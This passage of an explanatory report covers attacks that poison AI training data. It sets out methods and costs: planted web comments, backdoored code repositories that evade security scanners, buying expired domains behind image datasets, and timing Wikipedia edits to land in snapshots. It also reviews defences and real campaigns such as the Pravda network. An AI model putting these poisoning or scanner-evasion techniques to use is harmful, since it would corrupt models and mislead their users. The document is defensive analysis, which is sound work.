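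The effect of the poison also depended on its format. The results in the table come from text laid out as a conversation between a user and an assistant, which a developer could easily filter. When the researchers removed the speaker labels to make the text look more like an ordinary comment, the largest model still shifted by 18.2 points after pretraining. After fine-tuning, the shift was −0.3 points, so no measurable effect remained. With plain question-and-answer labels, the shift after fine-tuning was +2.2 points. The comments that are hardest to filter therefore had the least effect on the finished assistant, but a company that uses the base model without this fine-tuning would get nearly the full effect.

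These doses are also much larger than 250 documents. The 1.3-billion-parameter model was trained on about 52 billion tokens, so a 0.001% share is 520,000 tokens, or about 10,000 comments of around 50 tokens each. If each comment has a 4% chance of surviving into the training data, an attacker would have to post about 260,000 of them. The same share of Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens would require more than a million surviving comments.

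It is unclear whether the effect of this kind of poison depends on its share of the training data or on the number of poisoned documents. At 0.001%, the largest model saw twenty times as many poisoned tokens as the smallest and shifted almost four times as far, which suggests that the number matters at least somewhat. Until someone tests this directly, a threat model shouldn't combine the 250-document figure with the brand experiments as if they described the same attack.

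### Public code

Models that write programs learn from public repositories, the project folders that programmers share on sites such as GitHub. *You Autocomplete Me* (Schuster, Song and colleagues, 2020) was an early study of poisoning through these repositories. Code-completion tools at the time suggested the next few words of a program. They trained on thousands of repositories, and the owner of any one of these could add any files to it.

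The attacker wants the tool to suggest insecure choices, such as ECB, an encryption mode that reveals which blocks of the original data are identical. The trigger is the place in a program where a developer has to choose an encryption mode, so programmers supply it themselves as they work.

The researchers added sets of at least 800 poisoned files to a training set drawn from 2,800 popular repositories. Before the attack, a completion model based on GPT-2 never ranked ECB first. Afterwards it did so in 100% of test files, and its accuracy on other code did not drop. The same attack never made ECB the top suggestion of Pythia, an older type of network. When the attack was meant to affect only one project's files, ECB became GPT-2's top suggestion in 49.5% of those files, but also in 22% of files from other projects.

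The researchers assumed that the poisoned repositories would be in the training set, and argued that an attacker could arrange this. Developers typically selected training repositories by their stars, which are public endorsements from other users, and about 600 stars put a repository among the top 5,000 for Python. Anyone with a GitHub account can award a star, and several websites sold them.

The trade in stars has since become large. He, Kapravelos and colleagues (2024), in *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub*, searched GitHub's records from July 2019 to December 2024 for groups of accounts that awarded stars in lockstep, and for accounts that did almost nothing but award stars. They found 6.0 million suspected fake stars and 18,617 repositories with campaigns to collect them. Most of these stars promoted short-lived repositories that spread malware to human visitors, and there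 is no sign that the buyers were targeting training data. Still, an attacker can buy enough stars to pass a filter that requires a minimum number. The risk is somewhat limited because many of the repositories vanish soon afterwards, so a later snapshot would miss them.

In *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) are more cautious about how easily attackers can get poisoned code into training data. An attacker can promote their own repository or propose changes to a popular one, but both take work, and neither guarantees that anyone will collect the code. The researchers expect the share of poisoned code to be very low in practice. In their experiments, however, 20 poisoned samples among 454,451 were enough to plant a backdoor in models that summarize code.

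This result comes from fine-tuning fairly small models for one task, and it depended heavily on the training settings. In one test with a poison rate of 0.05%, the backdoor worked more than 30% of the time when the model was trained on one example at a time, and never when it was trained on larger batches. Someone who posts code on GitHub can't choose the batch size and probably doesn't know it.

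Developers can scan code for known weaknesses before training on it, and several later attacks are designed to evade these scans. In *TrojanPuzzle*, Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues (2023) put the insecure code in comments and documentation strings, the explanatory text inside a program, which security scanners usually ignore. They poisoned 0.2% of a fine-tuning set and generated ten suggestions per prompt with a 350-million-parameter model. At least one suggestion was insecure for 41.25% of the relevant prompts, compared with 41.88% when the poison was in ordinary code. The rate was 20.42% for a version that also left out the most suspicious part of the insecure code, so that a search for the whole phrase would find nothing. *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* (2024) used GPT-4 to rewrite vulnerable code so that neither conventional scanners nor language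 models detected the weakness.

*Poison with Style* (Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) describes another attack, which uses a programmer's formatting style as the trigger. It avoids a questionable assumption in much earlier work, that an attacker could insert a special word into somebody else's prompt. But the attacker in this study fine-tunes a model and publishes it, which is model poisoning. The study provides no evidence that posting code could achieve the same result.

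None of this research gives an estimate for code like the one Graf and colleagues made. The experiments show what poisoned files do once they are in the training set, and the trade in stars suggests one way to get them there. It is still unknown how often a planted repository would pass a current developer's selection, deduplication and quality filters.

### Defences for this route

Graf and colleagues propose that developers use comment-aware extraction, which treats visitors' comments differently from the main text of a page. The extraction tool could remove comments, which would bring the second factor of the formula close to zero wherever it recognises them, but would also discard a lot of harmless discussion that models learn from. A milder version keeps the comments but filters them separately, so that a bad comment no longer gets through because it appears under a good article. The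 tool should be able to recognise comments on most pages, since 85% of the comment-bearing pages in the appendix used WordPress.

Developers could also compare copies of the same page from different crawls and treat text that visitors added in between as riskier. Common Crawl's repeated copies make this possible without new crawling. The signal is weak on its own, because new comments are normal and a page that appears for the first time has no earlier copy. The same claim appearing on hundreds of unrelated sites between two crawls would be a stronger signal. Developers can also give less weight to pages with forms that anyone can use without an account. Graf and colleagues suggest these measures but did not test them, so it is unknown how much data would be lost or how many false alarms they would cause.

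Scans of code have to cover comments and documentation as well as executable code, and stars don't prove that a repository is trustworthy. Methods that look for poison in a model's internal activity have done poorly. Schuster and colleagues tested two of them under generous conditions, giving each the attacker's own files as examples. In one test, the method caught 86% of the poisoned files but also flagged 81% of the clean ones. Wang and colleagues tried one of these methods, which looks for statistical outliers, on a set with very few poisoned samples, and it caught none of them. Schuster and colleagues got better results by pruning inactive parts of the network and retraining it on clean code, but this lowered accuracy by up to 2.3 percentage points for GPT-2 and 6.9 for Pythia.

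Website owners can reduce the first factor by requiring people to log in before they post, limiting how often they post and moderating what they write. The factors multiply, so if these steps block nine comments out of ten, the attacker has to try ten times as often. Owners already have a reason to take these steps, because spam annoys their readers, but a developer can't make them. A login requirement also makes attacks harder without preventing them. GitHub requires an account to award a star, and the sellers of fake stars registered accounts in bulk or recruited people who already had them.

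## Expired domains and scheduled snapshots

An attacker who posts a comment has to do it before a crawler arrives, usually without knowing when that will be. *Poisoning web-scale training datasets is practical* (Carlini et al., 2023) presents two attacks that are easier to time. In split-view poisoning, the attacker changes what a web address returns after a dataset has listed that address and before others download it. In frontrunning poisoning, the attacker edits a publicly editable source just before a scheduled copy. The copy keeps the edit even if somebody reverts it on the live site a few minutes later.

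### Datasets made of web addresses

Many large image datasets contain the web addresses of images rather than the images themselves. Hosting billions of images would be expensive and would raise privacy and copyright problems. The non-profit organisation LAION publishes some of the best known of these datasets, and its *Questions, answered* describes them as lists of image addresses with the captions found alongside. LAION downloaded the images to calculate how well each one matched its caption, then discarded them, so anyone who wants to train on the dataset has to download them again.

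Under this arrangement, a developer may receive a different picture from the one the maintainers checked. A website's owner rents its domain name and typically has to renew it every year. If the owner stops paying, anybody can register the name and decide what every address on it returns. A developer who later works through the list receives the new owner's picture, paired with the old caption. Florian Tramèr, one of the researchers, told IEEE Spectrum that nobody can guarantee a website will return the same thing in six months.

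The new owner cannot change the captions, which are in the published list, and cannot affect anyone who downloaded the pictures earlier. In threat-model terms, this attacker can alter items but not labels, and only after the domain lapses.

To measure the exposure, the researchers looked up the domains in ten datasets in May and August 2022, each time from two data centres. They counted a domain as expired if none of the four lookups found a record of it, and as buyable if a registrar (a company that sells domain names) also offered it for sale. They left out names that speculators already held, because these are slow and expensive to buy. The last two columns of the table are minimum figures.

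| Dataset | Listed images (millions) | On expired domains | Buyable for $10,000 in 2022 | Full downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2,323 | 0.29% | 0.02% | 7 |
| LAION-2B-multi | 2,266 | 0.55% | 0.03% | 4 |
| LAION-1B-nolang | 1,272 | 0.37% | 0.03% | 2 |
| COYO-700M | 747 | 1.51% | 0.15% | 5 |
| LAION-400M | 408 | 0.71% | 0.06% | 10 |
| Conceptual 12M | 12 | 1.19% | 0.15% | 33 |
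| CC-3M | 3.3 | 1.04% | 0.11% | 29 |
| VGG Face | 2.6 | 3.70% | 0.23% | 3 |
| FaceScrub | 0.10 | 4.51% | 0.79% | 7 |
| PubFig | 0.06 | 6.48% | 0.48% | 15 |

The oldest datasets, at the bottom, have the largest shares on expired domains because their domains have had the most time to lapse. A larger share can still mean fewer images. The buyable 0.48% of PubFig is fewer than 300 photographs, while 0.02% of LAION-2B-en is about 465,000 images. Even on the day COYO-700M was released, after nearly a year of collection, $10,000 would have bought control of 0.15% of its images.

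### What $60 bought in 2022

The cost of a share of a dataset depends on how many listed images each domain hosts and what the domain costs. Suppose that domain i hosts n_i of the dataset's N images and costs p_i dollars a year. An attacker who buys k domains gets:

$$\text{share} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{k} n_i \qquad \text{for a yearly cost of} \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i$$

The researchers ranked the buyable domains by images per dollar and added up the cost from the top of the list. At August 2022 prices, domains hosting 0.01% of the images in either LAION-400M or COYO-700M cost no more than $60 a year. For LAION-400M, 0.01% is 40,800 images. At an illustrative $12 per domain per year, $60 buys five domains, which would have to host an average of about 8,200 listed images each for LAION-400M and 15,000 for COYO-700M.

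Few lapsed domains host that many images, so the price per image rises quickly. At the same 2022 prices, $10,000 was enough to buy 0.06% of LAION-400M, which is about 170 times the money for six times the share. A maintainer can rank lapsed domains in the same way and first remove the addresses on those that host the most images for the lowest price. The maintainer would need to check the list regularly, because more domains will lapse.

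The researchers repeated the calculation with prices from July 2023 and found that $1,000 bought 0.05% of LAION-400M and 0.10% of COYO-700M. Both sets of prices are now out of date, and anyone assessing a dataset today has to look up which domains have lapsed since. But the conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact price, since 0.01% would cost $600 even at ten times the 2022 prices.

The 0.01% figure comes from an earlier experiment in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*. Carlini and Terzis planted a backdoor in an image model by poisoning 300 images, or 0.01% of CC-3M, and made the model misclassify one particular picture by poisoning only three images. But they could also write the captions, and their dataset was more than a hundred times smaller than LAION-400M, so neither result shows what a domain buyer could do to a large dataset.

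### Training a model on the replaced images

The researchers therefore trained a CLIP-type model, which learns to match pictures with captions, on their own copy of LAION-400M with some of the images replaced. Because someone who buys a domain can't edit the captions, the researchers looked for captions that already contained the word they wanted. For example, to make the model label an unrelated picture "apple", they chose 1,000 image addresses on domains that were for sale, all with captions that mentioned apples, and substituted that picture for each image in their copy.

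They tried this with ten pictures, and the model gave six of them the wrong label. In a second test, they paired ten harmless pictures with captions that the dataset had marked as unsafe, to make the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion treat the pictures as pornographic or otherwise unsuitable. This worked for nine of them. Carlini reports success rates of 60% and 90%, but these are rough figures because each test used only ten pictures.

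Each picture needed 1,000 poisoned items, or 0.00025% of the dataset. Sixty dollars could buy forty times as many, but the images also need suitable captions, so the cheapest domains may be unusable. The researchers kept the total domain cost for each test of ten pictures below $1,000, which is a better guide to the cost of an attack than the $60 figure. To save computing time, they put the poison for both tests, up to 20,000 items, into one training run, so the experiment doesn't show whether a single attack would work equally well. It also tested only chosen pictures, not a trigger that works on any image.

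### Who was still downloading

An expired domain is useful to an attacker only if people still download from it. The researchers bought six expired domains for each dataset, the three with the most images and three chosen at random, and logged the requests. Their server returned a "not found" error for every image request, so downloaders skipped the image, as they would have if the domain had stayed expired.

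The server received about 15 million requests a month, many of them from ordinary crawlers. The researchers counted an internet address as one full download only if it requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on their domains, including at least one from each of the six. At least half of its requests to those domains also had to be for images in the dataset. This method misses people who spread a download over several machines or take only part of a dataset, which is common with the billion-image lists. The downloads it does count are almost certainly real, because many visitors requested the images in the same random order as the published list.

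The researchers counted more than 800 downloads in six months. Carlini points out that everyone who downloaded one of these datasets in that period trusted him not to poison it. The count doesn't show how many of them trained a model, or whether anyone else used those models.

The researchers also looked for domains that had changed owner and now returned different images, a possible sign that someone had already carried out the attack. In CC-3M, for which they had the original images, they found one such domain among those hosting more than ten images. It belonged to a speculator whose server returned adverts. They found no malicious domain in LAION-400M either, but this search was weaker because about 4 million of the dataset's 5.6 million domains hosted at least one changed image, and the researchers could inspect only a few thousand.

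### Editing Wikipedia just before the copy

Anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles, but other editors often revert vandalism within minutes. An attacker who doesn't know when a developer will collect an article would need a lot of luck to have a malicious edit in place at that moment. However, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, doesn't allow crawlers to copy the live encyclopedia and instead offers regular snapshots, which developers train on. A snapshot preserves whatever an article contained when it was copied, including vandalism that editors later revert.

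That moment is easy to predict. At the time of the study, copying of the English edition started on the 1st and 20th of each month and took nearly a day. Several programs worked through the articles in order of ID number at a steady speed, and Wikimedia published the start time. The researchers estimated when the programs had copied each article in the previous snapshot from which edits it included and which it missed. They assumed that the next snapshot would take about as long to reach each article.

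This prediction has two sources of error. The researchers knew only the interval in which a program copied an article, so their estimate of the exact time was off by at most 27 minutes on average. Projecting that estimate forward to the next snapshot added an error of about 30 minutes in most cases. They concluded that an attacker could, on average, place an edit within an hour of the copy.

The other unknown is how long an edit lasts. Making test edits would have been vandalism, so the researchers collected 18 months of existing edits to the English edition and identified reversions by words that editors commonly use to describe them. About 32% of the reverted edits had stayed up for more than an hour.

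They combined the two parts in a formula for the share of articles in which a single edit would reach the snapshot:

$$A(a) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i \in D} \Big(1 - p_{rev}\big(\hat{t}_i + a;\; t_i^{high}\big)\Big) \cdot \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{t}_i + a \le t_i^{low}\big]$$

D is the set of articles and t̂_i is the predicted copying time of article i. The true time lies between t_i^low and t_i^high. The attacker edits at the predicted time plus an adjustment a, which is the same for all articles. The first factor is the chance that nobody reverts the edit before the latest possible copying time. The second is 1 if the edit comes no later than the earliest possible copying time, and 0 otherwise. Editing earlier makes the edit less likely to miss the copy but leaves more time for someone to revert it. With the best value of a, the result is 6.5%.

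This figure is deliberately low, because it allows only one attempt per article and counts an edit as a success only if it would have worked at both ends of the interval. But the researchers chose the value of a with hindsight, and they left out Wikipedia's blocks and edit rate limits. They don't expect anyone to poison 6.5% of the encyclopedia. The number is more useful as the chance that a single attempt succeeds, which is similar to the roughly 4% that follows from Graf and colleagues' figures for a comment on a page that has comments. However, the 4% already accounts for a developer's filters, while the 6.5% covers only the step into the snapshot.

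The effect on a model depends on how much the developer relies on Wikipedia. Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, an influential early language model, but is a tiny part of Olmo 3's data. Training sets for other languages often rely on it more heavily, and the Wikipedia editions in those languages may also be easier targets. The researchers repeated the estimate for 35 of these editions, and 22 had a higher figure than English. The median was 8.2% and the range was 0.95% to 25.3%. Smaller editions take less time to copy, so it is easier to predict when a page will be copied.

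### Hashes and the images they reject

The standard defence against split-view poisoning is a cryptographic hash, a short string calculated from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash, and with a modern method such as SHA-256 nobody knows how to make a different file with the same hash. The maintainer publishes a hash with each address, and the downloader discards any image that doesn't match. Hashing offers no protection if the image was already malicious when the maintainer calculated its hash.

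The drawback is that websites constantly resize, crop and recompress their pictures, and each of these harmless changes also produces a new hash. Carlini reports that of the 3.3 million original images in CC-3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A developer who insisted on a match would lose 1.8 million available images, almost certainly to exclude very few malicious ones.

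Perceptual hashes describe roughly what a picture looks like, so they tolerate small changes. COYO-700M came with them. Checking images against these hashes would keep many of the resized ones, but it offers little protection against an attacker who knows about the check, because the attacker can design a poisoned picture to produce the expected hash.

A developer could also combine hashes with ownership records, rejecting a changed image only if its domain has changed hands since the maintainers compiled the list. The researchers used this combination to search for past attacks, and in CC-3M it flagged only a handful of domains. Nobody appears to have tested it as a filter. It would require ownership records for millions of domains, and those records can be misleading. Two of the domains in CC-3M seemed to have new owners, but the old owners had let the registrations lapse and then renewed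 them.

Publishing hashes also achieves nothing if nobody checks them. PubFig and FaceScrub already had hashes before the study, but no official download program. Among the six most popular unofficial programs for each dataset, the researchers found only one that could verify the hashes. The one for PubFig did so only if the user ran a separate script.

### Making the snapshot harder to predict

The researchers proposed countering frontrunning by giving editors more time to revert a bad edit before it becomes permanent. One way is to copy articles in random order, so that an attacker has to keep an edit in place for the whole run. Editors took 2.5 hours on average to revert vandalism on the English edition. If copying takes 24 hours, a single edit is present for about a tenth of that time, and the researchers estimate that random order would protect 89.5% of articles.

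The remaining 10.5% is better compared with the 32% of reverted edits that stayed up for over an hour, which suggests that random order would cut the attacker's chances to about a third. It isn't comparable with the 6.5% for the existing procedure, because that figure is a deliberately low estimate. Random order would require little change, since copying the English edition already takes nearly a day. It would help less against an attacker who used new accounts to restore the edit each time it was reverted.

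The other proposal is to take the snapshot, wait, and apply any reversions that trusted editors make in the meantime. According to the researchers, extending the review time from five minutes to a day would raise the share of vandalism that editors catch from 50% to 90%. Developers would get the snapshot a day later, and Wikimedia would have to decide whose reversions to accept, because an attacker could otherwise use the waiting period to remove good text. Neither measure helps much with rarely visited articles or with false statements that look correct to editors.

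### What has changed since 2023

The researchers told the maintainers of all ten datasets about the problem before publishing. CC-3M, Conceptual 12M, LAION-400M and the three parts of LAION-5B (the first three rows of the table) then added SHA-256 hashes. The researchers also added a hash check to img2dataset, the program that sent about three quarters of the requests to their domains. Users have to switch the check on. The maintainers of LAION-400M made their hashes optional because many users would rather have the extra images.

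MMC4-FF, Falcon RefinedWeb and OBELISC, three datasets that appeared in 2023 after the study first came out, still had no hashes. Between 0.09% and 0.24% of their images were on expired domains. Reviewers for the security conference that published the study in 2024 objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing, so it reveals no new kind of weakness. The researchers replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacked these checks. The reply matters more to a developer, because an attacker can exploit a missing check even if the check is standard.

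According to LAION (2024), its revised dataset, Re-LAION-5B, is still a list of links, with 5.5 billion entries. Because of the poisoning study, LAION calculated hashes of the original images in early 2023, and it relies on them to keep unknown images out of training sets. It also compared the hashes with child-protection organisations' lists of known abuse images, which helped it find and remove 2,236 suspect links without opening any of them.

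These hashes have two limits. First, they date from months after LAION compiled the list, and LAION normally discards its pictures. If it had to download them again to calculate the hashes, an image that somebody replaced before early 2023 would count as the genuine one. Second, LAION describes them as MD5 hashes, an older type for which people can construct two different files with the same hash. A website's original owner could in principle have prepared a harmless picture and a poisoned one with the same hash in advance, but someone who buys the domain later can't exploit this weakness, because matching the hash of an existing picture is still impractical.

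Link lists are still used for video too. LAION's *Open by default* describes LAION-BVD, which contains 1.3 billion video addresses and 80 million downloaded videos. The addresses belong to particular platforms, and a large platform is unlikely to let its domain lapse, so deleted or replaced videos are probably a greater concern there than expired domains.

Datasets that include the content itself avoid split-view poisoning because developers don't have to fetch anything from the original websites. Common Crawl stores copies of pages, so a domain that lapses after the crawl doesn't endanger developers who train on those copies. But if an attacker buys the domain before the crawl, the copy will contain the attacker's page, and there is no earlier trusted version to compare it with. Developers can also verify hosted files. In *File checksums*, jwkirchenbauer, a user of the data-sharing site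 Hugging Face, asked for a way to check a large download, and a staff member replied that the site's storage already names each file by its SHA-256 hash. Checking the hash confirms that the download matches the upload, but doesn't show whether the upload was clean.

Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness in its snapshots before the study came out. The 2024 version of the study still described copying in ID order as the current method and did not report that Wikimedia had adopted either proposal. A developer who uses a newer snapshot should check how Wikimedia makes it now. They can apply the second defence without Wikimedia's help by comparing the snapshot with the public edit history and removing text that editors reverted soon after the copy.

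## Deliberate campaigns to influence training data

The attacks in the last two sections are mostly researchers' demonstrations. Outside the laboratory, propagandists, protesters and thieves have published false material that chatbots later repeated, and some of these people openly want AI models to learn from it. In most cases, the chatbot could have found the material by searching the web while it answered, which does not change the model's weights. Journalists still tend to call all of these cases training-data poisoning.

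### How to show that training caused an answer

Sometimes an effect appears too quickly to have come from training. Schneier's post *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who wrote about an invented hot-dog-eating championship on a personal website, claiming first place among technology reporters. Less than 24 hours later, Google's Gemini app was repeating the claim. Developers don't train and release a large model within a day, so Gemini almost certainly found the page by searching, even though the post's title refers to training data.

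With slower campaigns, a tester has to switch search off so that the model can use only what it learned in training. The tester also needs one model from before the campaign and one from after it, because a claim that the older model repeats must have come from somewhere else. The claim has to appear only in the campaign's material and be one that a model would be unlikely to guess.

The newer model may also be more inclined to agree with whatever a question assumes. To correct for this, the tester can ask both models about similar false claims that nobody has published. If r is the share of answers that repeat a claim with search off, then:

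$$\text{effect} = \big(r^{\text{after}}_{\text{planted}} - r^{\text{before}}_{\text{planted}}\big) - \big(r^{\text{after}}_{\text{unpublished}} - r^{\text{before}}_{\text{unpublished}}\big)$$

Suppose the newer model repeats 20% of the planted claims and the older one repeats 5%, a rise of 15 points. If the rate for unpublished claims also rises, from 5% to 12%, only the remaining 8 points are evidence that the campaign worked. If the developer has released the training data, the tester can also search it for the planted claims, which is more direct.

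### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected campaign is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish claims from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators in dozens of languages. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) describes its origins and size. Viginum, a French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, traced the sites to TigerWeb, an IT company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024. The sites have few readers; one of the English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month.

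The American Sunlight Project concluded that the network was probably writing for machines, and called the tactic "LLM grooming". There is other evidence that Russian propagandists want to influence AI. John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow, told a conference there in January 2025 that spreading Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". Lautman's *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies* summarises Bloomberg's reporting on leaked plans from the Social Design Agency, a Russian organisation under Western sanctions. The plans include reference websites intended for AI datasets and more than 200,000 webpages aimed at Germany. They show what the agency wanted to do, but not that it succeeded, and they are not evidence about TigerWeb's intentions.

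NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the Pravda network had spread. It asked about each claim in three ways: with a neutral question, with a question that assumed the claim was true, and with a prompt designed to produce misinformation. Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the claim, 48.22% refuted it and the rest did neither. Fifty-six answers linked to Pravda articles containing false claims.

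Search explains at least some of these answers. One chatbot cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025, two weeks before NewsGuard published its results. But about 151 answers repeated a false claim, and at least 95 of them had no link to a Pravda site. Two of the chatbots never cite sources. The other chatbots may have learned the claim in training, found it on another website, or agreed with a leading question. NewsGuard's method can't distinguish between these explanations, because all 15 claims came from the network and all ten chatbots were current products.

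Accounts of the audit differ on whether its result came from retrieved data or training data. The summary in NewsGuard's *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) refers to the chatbots' "retrieved data", although the full text also explains grooming as saturating training data. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) presents the result as an effect of training, which the audit did not establish.

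DFRLab, part of the US think tank the Atlantic Council, asked whether Wikipedia might indirectly carry the Pravda network's claims into training data. *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) reports that Wikipedia contributors had cited Pravda sites as sources, including in small editions such as Bashkir (28 links) and Tatar (25). Most of the links went to one early site in the network. DFRLab also found Pravda content in answers from ChatGPT and Gemini. The Wikipedia route is plausible because a developer who blocks the Pravda domains would still collect a Wikipedia sentence based on one of their articles. But DFRLab counted links on Wikipedia, not documents in a training set, and the chatbots could have found the content by searching the web.

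### Grooming or gaps in coverage

In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) argued that chatbots cite Pravda sites mainly on topics that better sources barely cover. In April 2025, they asked four chatbots 13 questions, four times from Manchester and four times from Bern. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four answers used a Pravda link to support a false claim. About a third of the other 30 treated the Pravda site as one side of conflicting reports, which still gives it some credibility.

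Three of the questions concerned well-known claims that major news outlets had refuted, and none of the answers to these cited Pravda. Five questions from NewsGuard's audit produced 14 citations of Pravda, and five questions about details that appeared only in Pravda stories, such as supposed biological laboratories in Armenia, produced the other 20. This pattern fits the researchers' explanation, but three well-known claims are a small comparison group, and almost all the citations came from one chatbot, Microsoft's Copilot.

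The gap between 5% and NewsGuard's 33% probably has several causes. NewsGuard used leading and malicious prompts, tested more chatbots, and counted an answer as misinformation if it repeated a false claim with only a caveat. Alyukov and colleagues criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, which makes the difference hard to investigate. UTS (2025) published an informal retest that November, in which ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of NewsGuard's false claims and cited no Pravda sites.

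Gaps in coverage don't rule out deliberate manipulation. A propagandist gains most by publishing on topics that nobody else covers, and Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that people can create such gaps artificially. Riddle, a website about Russian politics, also argues that the two sets of findings are compatible. Alyukov and colleagues' evidence against grooming is also weaker for training than for search because, according to their methodological appendix, they let each chatbot decide whether to search the web, so they did not isolate what the models had learned.

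Later studies cover more answers and newer models. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) examines answers about Latvia's parliamentary election. For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index chose topics with little mainstream coverage. News reports describe two further results. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) covers a study by the British think tank Demos of claims from a sanctioned Russian organisation, and Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty* covers an analysis of the German Pravda site by the broadcaster NDR.

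| Study | Answers tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | 18,263 answers from four search assistants | Cited sources owned or influenced by hostile states in 34.6% of Russian answers, 9.8% of English and 4.0% of Latvian |
| GDI | 128 on contested topics from each of two models | Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims in 70%, Mistral Large in 71% |
| Demos, as InternetUA reports | 3,000 answers from five models | About one in six supported or amplified the claims |
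| NDR, as Centrum.cz reports | 30 questions | Cited the Pravda network in two cases |

The percentages aren't comparable, because GDI looked for weak spots while the Latvian study covered an election that ordinary voters might ask about. Both studies suggest that search contributed to the results. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that citations of these sources did not increase before the election, and they attribute the differences mainly to how the assistants retrieve information. GDI describes models that look up a topic and find little except Kremlin-aligned sites. Demos also warns about people placing false material on credible-looking sites for chatbots to find when they search.

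The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* estimates that chatbots give users in the EU at least 500,000 Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine every month. The organisation multiplied population figures by the share of people who use chatbots for news, then used Google search trends to estimate how often they ask about Ukraine. An error at any step affects the final number, and people may ask chatbots about different subjects from those they search for on Google. Because the estimate only measures exposure, it doesn't show whether the claims came from training.

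The Pravda network could also have influenced training. Its 3.6 million articles from 2024 equal about 0.0014% of the 252.6 billion documents that the Olmo team started with. If crawlers collected them all and filters treated them like average pages, their share of the final dataset would be similar to the smallest dose in Graf and colleagues' brand experiments. But those experiments concentrated the poison on a few claims about brands, while the network spreads its articles over many subjects and languages. Deduplication would also remove many of the articles because they are copies.

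A before-and-after comparison is difficult because the network mostly republishes other people's claims, so a model that repeats one may have learned it from Russian state media. The translation errors that NDR found on the German site might be distinctive enough to trace to the network. If a newer model reproduced one of these errors with search switched off, and an older model did not, that would be much better evidence of training on the network's text than any of the audits provides.

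### Poisoning as protest

Poison Fountain, a project that started in January 2026, tries to make AI companies' crawlers collect data that will damage their models. The news site Futurism repeated a claim from The Register's source that the project's members work for major US AI companies. Futurism described the possible damage as theoretical in an article published about a week after the launch, too early to see an effect on a newly trained model. It is unclear whether the project has affected any model since.

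Even with search switched off, an outsider would struggle to measure the effect of an untargeted attack, because the attack plants no distinctive claim to look for and one released model can be worse than another for many reasons. A developer could run a better test by training two small models, one with the poisoned data its crawlers collected and one without.

Protesters may also overestimate what a small amount of poisoned data can do. An article from The Conversation, reposted on SoylentNews, says that 250 documents could compromise the output of models of any size. That figure comes from a backdoor attack that needed a trigger phrase, so it doesn't apply to an attack meant to make a model worse for everybody.

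Some protesters post false stories instead of gibberish. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group with 46,000 followers whose members posted that Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June 2026. For a time, the AI summary in the search engine DuckDuckGo repeated the claim. The claim is distinctive, but search summaries are built from search results, so its appearance there is not evidence that any model learned it. Reddit told AdNews that it had not acted against the group because its posts were clearly satire.

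Website owners can also set crawler traps, programs that generate an endless series of linked junk pages for crawlers that ignore requests to stay away. A trap can waste a crawler's time and bandwidth even if every page is later discarded, which may be enough for an owner who only wants to discourage crawling. Poisoning a model this way is harder, because quality filters target this kind of text and a developer can exclude the whole site. Heavy crawler traffic to a trap is therefore not evidence that the junk reached a model.

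### Nightshade and image protection

*Nightshade* (2023) presents a more targeted tool for artists, aimed at particular words in a prompt. The program changes an image slightly before its owner publishes it. To a person, the picture still matches its caption, which makes the poison clean-label, but an image generator trained on it will represent it as something quite different. With enough such pictures of dogs, for example, a model might learn to draw another animal when somebody asks for a dog.

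The paper argues that artists have little power against AI companies and that a tool like Nightshade could give them some. A small number of altered images can be enough to affect a model, and checking billions of pictures for them would be expensive. It also argues that Nightshade helps artists even if developers detect it, because developers who filter out the altered pictures no longer train on the artist's work. The researchers released Nightshade as a standalone app for Windows and Mac.

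Glaze, an earlier tool by the same group, is meant to stop a model from imitating an artist's style. *GLEAN* (2024) reports promising results on Glaze version 2.1 from isolating and removing the noise that the tool adds. Other researchers have removed Glaze's changes by regenerating the picture with an image model, or by adding random noise to the picture and then enlarging it. These experiments tested Glaze, so they don't establish how well the same methods work on Nightshade. They do show a general weakness of such tools, which is that a developer can apply any later removal method to copies that crawlers have already collected and the artist can no longer update.

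If Nightshade had worked on a commercial image generator, the effect would be easier to attribute than Poison Fountain's, because image generators can draw without searching the web and a swap between two specific concepts is distinctive. A tester would compare versions of the generator from before and after the poisoned images spread, and check that unpoisoned concepts had not changed in the same way. The researchers' experiments show that the method can work, but they don't show whether enough artists have used it on the same concepts to affect a particular product.

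### The protesters' reasons and the objections

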